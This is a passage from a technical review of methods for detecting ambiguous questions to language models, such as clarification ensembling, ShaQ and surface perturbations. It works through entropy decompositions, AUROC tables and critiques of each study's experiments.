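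Training several large language models is expensive, so Hou and colleagues also tried approximating an ensemble by prompting one model with five different sets of worked examples. The resulting estimate of aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

The formula is the same for any kind of rewrite. Cox and colleagues could call the between-rewrite term epistemic because their paraphrases were all supposed to mean the same thing. Clarifications differ from paraphrases in that each one should select a different interpretation.

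It can be hard to tell whether a rewrite is a paraphrase or a clarification, because that depends on what the rewrite does, which may not be what the prompt asked for. Hou and colleagues asked for paraphrases instead of clarifications in their tests on ordinary trivia and maths problems. In one maths problem, John spent 6 hours boating, half that time swimming, and 6 hours watching shows. The next sentence is "This was 30% of the time he spent." John spent another 40% sightseeing, and the question is how long that took. If "this" means only the shows, the answer is 8 hours. If it means everything so far, the answer is 20. The paraphrases got different answers, which Hou and colleagues attributed to ambiguity in the problem. That is a reasonable reading, but it means that some of the supposed paraphrases had worked as clarifications.

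Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object mainly to calling the within-rewrite term epistemic, because answers can vary even when the question is clear and the model knows everything relevant. Tomov and colleagues' question about one essential component of the fire triangle shows this. A model that splits its answers evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen has a within-rewrite term of 1.58 bits, even though it knows all three correct answers.

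Their alternative has three terms. Let z be the question the user really has in mind and θ the model. Write q(z,θ) for that model's answer distribution on that question, q(θ) for the same model's answers pooled over the possible questions, and q for the pool over all models as well. Then

H(q) = E[H(q(z,θ))] + E[KL(q(z,θ)‖q(θ))] + E[KL(q(θ)‖q)]

The first term is "residual aleatoric" uncertainty, which remains even when the user's meaning is known. The middle term is "specification uncertainty", the expected gain from learning that meaning. The last term is epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement between models. With a single model the last term is zero, and the other two are the same as Hou and colleagues' split. Vashurin and colleagues match each term to an action. A system can decline to answer in response to residual aleatoric uncertainty, ask the user to clarify in response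 to specification uncertainty, and get a better model in response to epistemic uncertainty.

This seems to be the clearest account so far, because it doesn't force every cause of variation into two categories. It still doesn't detect confident errors. A model that gives the same wrong name every time has a within-rewrite term of zero, and if all the models in an ensemble share the mistake, the epistemic term is zero too. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) still uses the older labels, applying the two-way split to groups of answers and calling the within-rewrite term epistemic.

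### The original experiments

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers. The method's AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy, 0.586 for repetition and 0.550 for asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous. When they replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-8B, a small open model they had trained on AmbigQA's clarifications, the AUROC was 0.671.

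Some of this lead may come from GPT-4 rather than from comparing answers, since the competing methods used GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 outputs "No clarification needed", the question has only one version, so the between-rewrite term is zero whatever the answers are. The score therefore depends partly on GPT-4's classification of the question, given 16 worked examples. A useful further test would measure how well this classification performs by itself.

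With the clarifications that AmbigQA's human workers wrote, the AUROC rose to 0.898. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that better clarifications would improve the method. That is probably true, but the figure is weak evidence of how much, because AmbigQA has separate clarifications only for questions labelled ambiguous. A program that checked whether a question had any would reach an AUROC of 1 without querying a model.

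The clear questions averaged 0.53 in this test, which would be impossible if each had only one version. They must have had several rewrites, most likely generated by a model. Results on a second dataset, AmbigInst, also suggest this, since clear items there averaged 0.10 whether the clarifications were generated or came from the dataset. If so, the label determined which kind of rewrite a question got, and the ambiguous questions got versions that people had written specifically because the answers differ. The 0.898 is better evidence that GPT-3.5 responds to good clarifications than that any detector could reach this level.

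Hou and colleagues built AmbigInst to test ambiguous instructions. ChatGPT wrote task descriptions such as "Sort the names alphabetically", which doesn't specify first names or surnames, and "Determine the length of a sentence", which doesn't specify words or characters. The researchers kept 15 of these tasks, with 214 inputs. For comparison, they took ten tasks from an existing dataset and reworded them to remove ambiguity, which brought the total to 364 inputs.

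On AmbigInst the AUROC was 0.813, against 0.660 for semantic entropy. It is not surprising that the method scored higher here than on AmbigQA, because the researchers designed AmbigInst's ambiguities to be explicit, while many of AmbigQA's only become apparent after some research. AmbigInst is also a weaker test than its 364 inputs suggest, because they cover only 25 tasks, and the ambiguous and clear tasks come from different sources. Not all of the 15 tasks labelled ambiguous meet the stricter definition in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*. For example, one asks for the capital of South Africa, which has three capitals.

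Hou and colleagues ran two further experiments on the clarifications themselves. In one, they fed the clarified questions back through the whole method, and the average ambiguity score dropped sharply on both datasets, as it should if the clarifications work. But the same prompt produced the clarifications in both rounds, and any question left unchanged in the second round automatically scores zero, so the drop partly reflects the clarification model's consistency with its own earlier output.

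In the other experiment, one of the listed answers to an ambiguous question was treated as the one the user wanted. The model's answers to the clarifications included the wanted answer more often than its answers to the original question did, and the rate rose with the number of clarifications. The improvement was larger on AmbigInst than on AmbigQA. Some increase is inevitable, since every extra clarification gives the model another chance to produce the wanted answer. Still, a system that offers the user a short menu of interpretations needs this increase.

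### Later results and a softer entropy

No later test has matched the original AmbigQA result. The table compares the between-rewrite term with semantic entropy on answers to the unaltered question, both measured by AUROC. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the clarifications. The rows for Vashurin and colleagues show their specification term, a version of the between-rewrite term.

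| Test | Answering model | AmbigQA questions | Semantic entropy | Between-rewrite term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 200 | 0.549 | 0.717 |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 200 | 0.533 | 0.635 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 200 | 0.461 | 0.595 |
| Lee, Yoon and Lee | GPT-4 | 200 | 0.572 | 0.607 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Gemma E4B | 1,971 | 0.487 | 0.668 |
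| Vashurin and colleagues | Mixed models | 1,971 | 0.500 | 0.602 |

An AUROC from 200 questions has a margin of error of about 0.08, so chance may explain part of the decline. The settings also differed, since Lee, Yoon and Lee allowed only three clarifications with five answers each, and gave the clarification model a few fixed examples instead of 16 similar ones. An AUROC between 0.60 and 0.67 is a more realistic estimate than 0.717. The method has beaten semantic entropy in every test, although in Lee, Yoon and Lee's test the lead was small enough to be due to chance.

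The clarification methods' lead isn't simply due to having more answers. In Walha and colleagues' tests, these methods used about 57 answers per question. When semantic entropy also used 57 answers from Phi-4, its AUROC rose only from 0.533 to 0.550.

Clarifications helped less on the CoQAR-U dataset, where Vashurin and colleagues compared 1,000 intact questions with damaged versions. With Gemma E4B, the specification term had an AUROC of 0.771, but plain entropy without clarifications reached 0.761. When a question is missing information that the model clearly needs, the model's answers may vary enough for ordinary sampling to detect the problem.

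Walha and colleagues' own method, Spectral Uncertainty, keeps the same split but doesn't sort answers into groups. It turns each answer into an embedding and builds a matrix K of the similarities between n answers. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, a measure borrowed from quantum physics:

H = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n

Two answers with similarity s give eigenvalues of (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit for unrelated answers (s = 0) and 0 bits for identical ones (s = 1), as with ordinary entropy. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.811 bits, so answers that partly agree count as partly different. The ambiguity score is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy of the answers within each clarification, and it can't be negative.

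AUROC on AmbigQA rose modestly, from 0.635 to 0.692 with Phi-4 and from 0.595 to 0.604 with Llama 4 Maverick, but fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.648, with the largest of three Qwen-3 models. The gains were much larger on AmbigInst, from 0.717 to 0.864 with Phi-4 and from 0.697 to 0.860 with Llama 4 Maverick.

A setting that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance may have contributed to the AmbigInst result. Many AmbigInst answers are the same list in a different order, and their embeddings are close together. Walha and colleagues therefore raised the setting from 1 to 100 for this dataset, which reduces the similarity of two answers at a distance of 0.4 from 0.85 to practically zero. They chose 100 by looking at the distances between answers, not at the labels, but anyone using the method on new data would also need to choose a value.

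Spectral Uncertainty was also faster than clarification ensembling, which needs a language model to group the answers. It took 32 seconds per question with Phi-4 on older hardware, compared with 140 seconds for clarification ensembling. Semantic entropy with ten answers took 4 seconds.

### Which phrase is ambiguous?

A single score can show that a question is unclear, but not which part. ShaQ, which Lee, Yoon and Lee presented in May 2026, divides the between-rewrite term among the phrases of the question. One prompt marks the ambiguous phrases, or the place where a detail is missing. Another generates up to three premises for each phrase, such as "*The Jungle Book* refers to the 2016 film". The model then answers the question five times under every combination of premises, and a final prompt groups all the answers together.

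To divide the uncertainty, ShaQ borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a way of sharing a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. The players here are the ambiguous phrases. For any set A of phrases, the value function is the expected fall in entropy from clarifying just those phrases:

v(A) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | premises for A)]

Clarifying nothing is worth v(∅) = 0, and clarifying everything is worth the whole between-rewrite term. A phrase's share is the amount it adds, averaged over all the orders in which one could clarify the phrases. With two phrases there are two orders, so

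φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The question "In which year did the first Harry Potter come out?" could refer to the book or the film, and to its release in Britain or the United States. The book came out in 1997 in Britain and in 1998 in the United States, and the film came out in 2001 in both. If the model knows these dates and the four combinations are equally likely, the pooled answers are 1997 and 1998 with a probability of 25% each and 2001 with 50%, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits.

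If the user specifies only the title, the film leaves no uncertainty and the book leaves 1 bit, an average of 0.5 bits. So v(title) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit. If the user specifies only the country, two equally likely years remain in either case, so v(country) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. Specifying both leaves nothing, and v(both) = 1.5 bits. The shares are

φ(title) = ½ (1) + ½ (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 bit

φ(country) = ½ (0.5) + ½ (1.5 − 1) = 0.5 bits

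The system should ask about the title first, and if the user means the film, it has no need to ask about the country.

The order of clarification makes no difference in this example, but often it does. Lee, Yoon and Lee describe a man in a suit who walks into a bank, and ask whether he went there to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. If the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial institution, the pooled entropy is 0.811 bits. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.311 bits, and clarifying it second removes 0.5. Each phrase's Shapley share is the average, 0.406 bits, and the two shares add up to the total. A simpler rule would credit each phrase with the entropy removed by clarifying it last, but this would give each phrase 0.5 bits, and their sum of 1 bit would exceed the total.

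ShaQ can't represent one kind of interaction that Lee, Yoon and Lee want it to capture. They note that learning the man is a bank robber practically rules out the riverbank, so the second phrase should matter less once the first is clear. But ShaQ writes the premises for each phrase separately and gives every combination equal weight, including the robber at the riverbank. When the premises C₁ and C₂ are independent in this way,

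I(Y;C₁|C₂) = I(Y;C₁) + I(C₁;C₂|Y)

The last term is never negative, so clarifying one phrase cannot make another matter less. For future work, Lee, Yoon and Lee suggest filtering out inconsistent combinations, which would remove this restriction.

### How well ShaQ detects ambiguity

ShaQ adds up the shares to decide whether a question is ambiguous. The shares always sum to the between-rewrite term, so the way the Shapley values divide that term does not affect the detection score. Any advantage over clarification ensembling must come from how the two methods produce their rewrites and answers.

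Lee, Yoon and Lee compared these methods on the AmbigQA questions and on 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, half of which are ambiguous. "Prompt ensemble" is Hou and colleagues' imitation ensemble with varied worked examples. All figures are AUROC scores.

| Dataset | Answering model | Prompt ensemble | Clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.603 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
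| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.559 | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.554 | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.467 | 0.507 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.543 | 0.513 | 0.765 |

On AmbigQA, the two clarification methods score too closely to tell apart with this number of questions, and clarification ensembling scores higher with GPT-5.4 mini. On AmbiEnt, ShaQ scores much higher with every model, while clarification ensembling with GPT-5.4 mini does no better than semantic entropy, at 0.576.

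The most likely explanation is that ShaQ's prompts produce better rewrites for this task. The prompts include an instruction to mark a phrase only if its interpretation could change the relation between the sentences, along with worked examples of each kind of ambiguity. A sentence pair with no marked phrases scores zero, so the first prompt already helps detect ambiguity. The answers also help. On the pairs where ShaQ marked at least two phrases, its AUROC was still 0.801, compared with 0.534 for clarification ensembling.

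Lee, Yoon and Lee also tested the simpler rule, which credits each phrase with what it adds when it is clarified last. Its AUROC was 0.504 on AmbigQA with GPT-4, which they regard as support for the Shapley value. But the two rules are identical by definition for a question with one ambiguous phrase, and with more phrases the simpler rule should give a total at least as large. The wide gap between their results probably comes from how the entropies were estimated. ShaQ computes every entropy from the same pool of answers to fully clarified questions, while they describe the simpler rule as using fresh answers to partly clarified questions. With one ambiguous phrase, the partly clarified question is the original, which a model may answer the same way every time. The measured uncertainty would then be zero, leaving nothing for the clarification to remove.

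### Does knowing the phrase help?

Lee, Yoon and Lee used a simulation to test whether the shares help a user fix a question. They took ambiguous AmbigQA questions that ShaQ or a competing method had scored highly, and had a language model play the user and rewrite each one. The model received an overall score from one of the methods and, with ShaQ, also the score for each phrase. They then measured how much the entropy of the answers fell and how many words the rewrite changed.

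| Feedback from | Fall in entropy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.033 | 6.5 |
| Prompt ensemble | −0.008 | 7.5 |
| Clarification ensembling | −0.063 | 6.8 |
| ShaQ | 0.039 | 5.5 |

ShaQ came first on both measures, but the differences are small and the averages cover only 33 questions. Entropy started at 0.375 and fell by about a tenth with ShaQ's feedback, hardly more than with feedback from semantic entropy. The shorter edits are more convincing, since a user who knows which phrase is unclear has less reason to rewrite the rest.

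The fall in entropy is also a poor measure of success here. A model that always answers the original snake question with "Holloway" starts at zero entropy, so no clarification can lower it. If the user specifies the 2016 film and the model is less sure of the answer for that film, the entropy rises even though the question is now clear. This could explain why some feedback seemed to make results worse. A better test would check whether the user got the answer they wanted.

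ShaQ can also mark phrases in conversation. In a staged interview between a doctor and a patient, it flagged "pretty dark", which could have meant infected phlegm or traces of blood. The doctor's next question was about blood. Lee, Yoon and Lee selected this example and about a dozen others to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often ShaQ flags phrases that didn't need clarifying.

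### Ambiguous questions to a medical database

How a model interprets a question can matter a great deal when it writes database queries. "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis, and each reading produces a plausible number. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) built a system called CLUES for such questions at the drug company Bayer.

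CLUES generates several interpretations and several answers to each, then computes two scores. The ambiguity score measures how much the interpretations differ. A language model judges how similar two interpretations are by whether they would lead to the same query or answer, so irrelevant differences should have little effect on the score. The instability score measures how much the answers vary when the interpretation is fixed, as the within-rewrite term does in the other methods.

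The obvious way to get the instability score is to subtract the ambiguity score from the joint entropy of interpretations and answers. With the smoothed version of von Neumann entropy that CLUES uses, this gave a negative number for 53% of the AmbigQA questions, because the matrices differ in size and the smoothing treats each one separately. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi instead remove from the answer similarities whatever the interpretations explain, using a matrix operation called the Schur complement:

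S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + εI)⁻¹ W_IR

Here W_RR holds the similarities between answers and W_II those between interpretations. W_RI and W_IR record which answer came from which interpretation, and ε is a small number that makes the inverse possible. The method sets any negative eigenvalues of S to zero and then computes the entropy of S.

The procedure as printed seems to lack a step. If two entirely different interpretations each get two identical answers, the behaviour is perfectly stable. But S is then almost zero, and the entropy formula gives such a matrix the highest possible score, 2 bits. If all four answers are different, the score is only 1 bit. The published results make sense only if the code handles this case differently.

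Those results are about predicting wrong answers, not detecting ambiguous questions. Every AmbigQA question in the test had at least two interpretations, which the dataset supplied. Across five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instability score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.550 for the entropy of the answers alone. On 109 medical questions with prepared interpretations, the AUROCs were 0.762 and 0.600, respectively.

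The advantage disappeared when CLUES had to generate the interpretations itself, as it would in practice. The instability score then had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.687 for plain answer entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. The ambiguity and instability scores were still useful together. The quarter of cases high on both contained 48 of the 95 errors, so a reviewer who checked only those would catch about half the errors. The error rate was 3.3% for cases high on ambiguity alone and 3.8% for cases high on instability alone. CLUES would send the first group back to the user and the second to an expert, but Ziletti and D'Ambrosi did not test whether either step would have corrected the errors.

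## Whether rewriting removes the ambiguity before it is measured

Paraphrasing, query extension and clarification ensembling all use a language model to rewrite the question. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that the model may settle on one meaning while rewriting. The detector would then measure the spread of answers to questions that are no longer ambiguous.

### From understanding to choosing

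They argue that a model has to understand a question before it can rewrite it, and that understanding an ambiguous question means choosing an interpretation. The rewrite therefore tends to express only that interpretation. For example, a model asked to rephrase the snake question might write "Who was the voice of Kaa in Disney's 1967 cartoon?", to which the only right answer is Holloway.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that most of the rewrites use the same interpretation. If half of them named the 1967 film and half the 2016 film, the answers would differ and the detector would work very well. But if each rewrite independently has a 0.95 probability of using the model's most common interpretation, the chance that ten rewrites all use it is about 60%, the same as for ten sampled answers with that probability. At a probability of 0.8 the chance is 11%, and at 0.99 it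 is 90%.

Rewriting is therefore worse than response sampling only if the model favors one interpretation more strongly when it rewrites than when it answers. If it answers the original question with "Holloway" 70% of the time, ten sampled answers will all be "Holloway" only 3% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten rewrites. But if it always answers "Holloway", sampling will never reveal the second film, while the same rewrites will reveal it 40% of the time.

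Rewrites are not always independent. Having the model write them all in one list helps, as it does with clarifications. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own latest version will probably do worse, because once one version names a film, later versions are likely to keep it.

### What happens to the other interpretation

The second step is doubtful as an account of what happens inside a model. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to detect ambiguous questions. The probe used activations from after the model had processed the question but before it began to answer. On AmbigQA, it was 91% to 95% accurate for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If understanding a question erased its ambiguity, the probe should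 have been much less accurate.

The accuracy is probably inflated, since a similar classifier in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' tests had an AUROC of only 0.73. The clear questions used for the probe contain context that the ambiguous ones lack, such as a date or place, so the probe may partly be detecting the extra detail. *FinInteract* (2026) reports a similar signal for financial questions in models with up to 35 billion parameters, but the same caveat applies because its clear inputs were the ambiguous questions with clarifying context added.

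A model can also represent an ambiguity internally but write down only one interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the general claim that training pushes models toward a single confident interpretation. More direct evidence comes from translation, a kind of rewriting that often forces a choice between meanings. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate each Chinese sentence into English 50 times. One phrase can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". Qwen2.5-7B produced the two meanings almost equally often before it was trained to follow instructions, but most models strongly favoured one meaning after such training.

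On the researchers' main dataset, the semantic entropy of this model's translations was 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for clear ones before instruction training, and 0.44 and 0.38 afterwards. The gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.06, which supports the argument because people mostly use instruction-trained models to write paraphrases. The relative gap shrank less, from 23% to 16%, and for the 32-billion-parameter version it rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. Instruction training seems to make all translations more uniform, not only those of ambiguous sentences.

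Some ambiguities remained after translation. If a Chinese pronoun could refer to either of two people, the English pronoun often could too. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, because a model doesn't need to resolve an ambiguous phrase if the translation can be ambiguous in the same way.

Models can also reword ambiguous questions without resolving the ambiguity when researchers tell them exactly what to leave out. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to reword property-database questions that lacked details such as the city. The prompt listed forbidden words that would have supplied the missing information, and a program checked that none appeared. People then reviewed 200 of the reworded questions and found none in which the model had resolved the ambiguity. However, this method requires knowing in advance what is missing, and that information isn't available when detecting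 ambiguity.

*Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) gives a rule of thumb that a change does not preserve meaning if it resolves an ambiguity by adding information that the context doesn't support. By this older standard, a paraphrase that does so is a bad paraphrase. The evidence fits a weaker version of Chen and colleagues' argument, in which models often write bad paraphrases of ambiguous questions but don't have to.

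### When choosing is the point

Clarification ensembling is less vulnerable to the objection because each clarification is supposed to choose an interpretation. The method needs the clarifications to cover at least two interpretations with different answers. Better coverage is probably part of the reason Hou and colleagues got better results with clarifications written by people.

Small models often fail to list every meaning of an ambiguous question. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list every meaning of ambiguous database questions. For instance, "rating" in "return the rating of each hotel" could mean the number of stars or the guests' reviews. A second model turned each meaning into a database query, and the researchers compared the results of these queries with those of the correct ones.

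On the AmbiQT dataset, the list led to at least one correct query for 82% of the questions but to all the correct queries for only 26%. Some of these failures may be errors in writing the queries. When the model reviewed its own list, complete coverage fell to 14% because it threw out valid interpretations. A model trained to fill in missing interpretations raised complete coverage to 53%. On a second dataset with other kinds of ambiguity, the same model raised coverage only from 17% to 19%.

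Larger models do better. Tang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 100 ambiguous questions whose interpretations they had corrected by hand. They first identified the answers the model could give reliably when shown the right clarification. Clarification ensembling recovered 85% of these on average, while sampling 50 answers to the original question recovered 58%. This model, at least, missed fewer interpretations when it was told to choose them than when its answers were sampled.

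Another possible reply is to treat the act of resolving the question as the signal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, have a model disambiguate a question x once, using whatever it knows, to produce a rewrite x′. They then measure how uncertain the model is about each successive word of the two texts and average over the words:

information gain = H(x) − H(x′)

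If the average entropy is 3.0 bits per word for the original and 2.4 for the rewrite, the gain is 0.6 bits per word. A large gain suggests that the model found something to specify, whichever interpretation it chose. But these entropies measure how predictable the question's words are, not how predictable its answers are. A rewrite could therefore score well just because it is longer and its later words are easy to guess from the earlier ones.

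The objection is therefore strongest against paraphrases, which are supposed to keep the ambiguity, and weakest against clarifications that cover the main interpretations.

### Edits made without understanding the question

Chen and colleagues' alternative is to change the question in ways that don't require a model to interpret it. Each surface perturbation must be small and must keep ambiguous questions ambiguous and clear ones clear.

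Their rule-based version has 11 rules:

- Four replace a verb, noun, adjective or adverb with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.
- Two expand or create contractions, as in "Who's" and "Who is".
- Three add an opening such as "According to the passage", "Hey so" or "Please answer the following question".
- Two change the question word, so that "Who won?" becomes "Which person won?"

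For example, the snake question could become "Hey so, who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which is just as ambiguous as before.

A second version uses signals inside the model to decide which words to change, but the model doesn't write the replacements. In one variant, a program calculates how much a small change to each word of the question would affect the probability of the answer's first word. It then tries up to four synonyms for each of the three words with the largest effect. Two other ways of ranking the words gave similar results, with AUROCs within about 0.02 of each other.

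The model then answers the original question five times and each edited version once. A program scores all the answers together, using the eigenvalue measure that Lin and colleagues developed for response sampling. The score is roughly the number of different meanings among the answers.

As motivation, Chen and colleagues cite the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping the useful part. If X is the original question, T the edited one and Y the label "ambiguous" or "clear", the goal is to minimise

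I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalises an edited question for keeping information about the original, and the second rewards it for keeping information about the label. The number β sets the balance between them. The researchers say they neither optimise this formula nor estimate its terms.

The second term captures their worry well, since rewrites that were all clear would reveal little about which originals were ambiguous. The first term fits the method badly because the rules leave most of the question unchanged, so I(X;T) stays very high, and a loose paraphrase could easily have a lower value. The formula also has no term for the model's answers, so it can't explain why a change of wording would make them differ.

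### Good results on images, mixed results on text

The tests used two sets of text questions and two of image questions. Abg-CoQA has questions about short passages, and each AmbigQA question came with a Wikipedia passage. The table gives AUROC scores. "No edits" is the same eigenvalue score computed from ten answers to the original question. For the image questions, the Qwen and Llama rows use different models that can process images.

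| Model | Method | Abg-CoQA | AmbigQA | AQuA (images) | VQ-FA (images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No edits | 0.521 | 0.498 | 0.644 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Qwen | Rules | 0.615 | 0.630 | 0.755 | 0.563 | 0.641 |
| Qwen | Internal signals | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.708 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| Llama | No edits | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.671 | 0.575 | 0.588 |
| Llama | Rules | 0.634 | 0.501 | 0.748 | 0.603 | 0.621 |
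| Llama | Internal signals | 0.607 | 0.562 | 0.712 | 0.636 | 0.629 |
| Gemma | No edits | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.557 |
| Gemma | Rules | 0.650 | 0.516 | 0.790 | 0.585 | 0.635 |
| Gemma | Internal signals | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.714 | 0.594 | 0.613 |

Both versions beat the unedited baseline on average for every model. Much of the rules' advantage comes from AQuA, where many questions don't specify which object in the picture they are about. Without AQuA, the rules would average between 0.58 and 0.60.

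The rules helped on AmbigQA only with Qwen. With Llama and Gemma they did no better than guessing and slightly worse than no edits, though the margin of error with 500 questions is about 0.05. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long passage leads the model to one interpretation whatever the wording. This is plausible, since a passage about the 1967 film would nearly settle what the snake question means. But Qwen received the same passages and scored 0.630. It was the smallest of the three models, at 4 billion parameters, and perhaps the most sensitive to wording.

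Pooling the answers to all the edits worked better than using any single rule. With Qwen on AmbigQA, AUROC rose from 0.587 with one rule to 0.607 with three and 0.630 with nine, and adding two more did not raise it further. Part of the rise could come from having more answers, since each rule adds some, but that can't easily explain why a single rule did better than ten answers to the original question.

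### Rules compared with model-written paraphrases

The most direct test of the argument is the comparison mentioned earlier, which used AQuA and a small Qwen model. AUROC was 0.708 with surface perturbations and 0.637 with paraphrases from a language model. Paraphrasing also made the average uncertainty score of the ambiguous questions lower than it was with no edits. Chen and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing can remove ambiguity that plain sampling would have detected.

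Paraphrasing didn't help detect ambiguity here, but the lower uncertainty score is not strong evidence that it removed much of the ambiguity. With no edits, AUROC on the same questions was 0.644, so paraphrasing hardly changed how well the score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. If it had mainly removed ambiguity, the two groups should have become harder to tell apart. The clear questions' scores probably fell as well. One possible reason is that the researchers' method uses the model's greedy answer to each edited question, while the baseline samples all ten answers at random. If the paraphrase test also used greedy answers, they would have varied less whatever the questions meant.

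A second test varied only what applied the rules. In one condition a program applied them, and in the other a language model received each rule as an instruction.

| Dataset | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| AmbigQA | 0.630 | 0.617 |
| AQuA | 0.755 | 0.715 |
| VQ-FA | 0.563 | 0.538 |

The program did better on all four datasets, as expected from the argument, but the differences are small. A language model would also tend to avoid clumsy edits such as "Who prevailed the game?", an example from the paper's list of rules. Such phrasing might change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to interpretation.

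Neither test included clarification ensembling, so the results don't show whether surface perturbations are better than a good set of clarifications.

### Can a synonym select a meaning?

A small edit can change how a question can be interpreted. AmbigQA relies on this, since Min and colleagues had workers resolve each ambiguous question with a minimal edit. The answer to "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" could be Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, or Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. Replacing "made" with "produced" leaves only Steinman as the answer.

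The synonym rules always use a word's most frequent sense in WordNet. When the ambiguity lies in the word being replaced, this can amount to choosing an interpretation. The question-word rules can also change the meaning of clear questions. Replacing "Who" with "Which person" in "Who won the 2018 World Cup?" seems to exclude the right answer, France, and replacing "When" with "At what time" can turn a question about a year into one about an hour.

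To support their claim that the edits preserve labels, Chen and colleagues compared embeddings of the original and edited inputs and found similarities of 0.88 to 0.999. For the text datasets, they compared the whole input, including the unedited passage, so a value near 1 is almost guaranteed. For the image questions, which they compared without the images, similarity was 0.88 to 0.92. High similarity is also weak evidence that the label stayed the same, because adding "1967" to the snake question would clarify it while changing very little of the text.

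An edit that selects one meaning doesn't always harm detection. If one edit leads to Steinman and another to Tyler, both names enter the pool and the score correctly rises. The method, like paraphrasing, even depends on accidental changes in meaning or on models being too sensitive to wording.

The errors on AQuA show what happens when a model isn't sensitive enough. With Gemma and the best threshold for these questions, the rules detected 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the 164 ambiguous questions they missed, 154 had an unclear reference, and for 69 of those the model gave at most two different answers across all the edits. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had sometimes settled on the most obvious object. The answering model can still choose an interpretation too early, even though surface perturbations stop a rewriting model from doing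 so.

### Ambiguity and ignorance in the same pool

Guesses about Mowgli can change with surface perturbations as well as with paraphrases, so a high score doesn't show why the answers differ. The 46 false alarms on AQuA fit this pattern. Of these, 22 were counting questions, and many others required the model to see fine detail.

The score can also depend on grammar. A question without an adjective, an adverb or a possible contraction triggers fewer rules and so gets fewer answers. The eigenvalue score tends to grow with the number of answers, so two equally clear questions could get different scores.

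The researchers' last experiment gives further evidence that the method detects unreliable answers in general. They selected up to three edits that had increased the spread of answers and showed Qwen3-4B each edited question with its most common answer. The model then had to give one final answer. As a control, they gave it a similar amount of evidence from extra answers to the original question. The table shows the percentage of final answers that exactly matched a correct one.

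| Questions | First answer | With extra answers to the original | With answers to the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 12.2 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| AmbigQA, clear | 16.3 | 25.2 | 34.4 |
| Abg-CoQA, ambiguous | 22.8 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| Abg-CoQA, clear | 17.1 | 20.3 | 25.2 |

The edits helped more than the extra answers, but the extra answers alone accounted for about half of the improvement. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Chen and colleagues explain that many clear questions also get unstable answers. This is reasonable, but it implies that instability isn't specific to ambiguity. Their detector was also supposed to prevent committing to one answer when a question is ambiguous.

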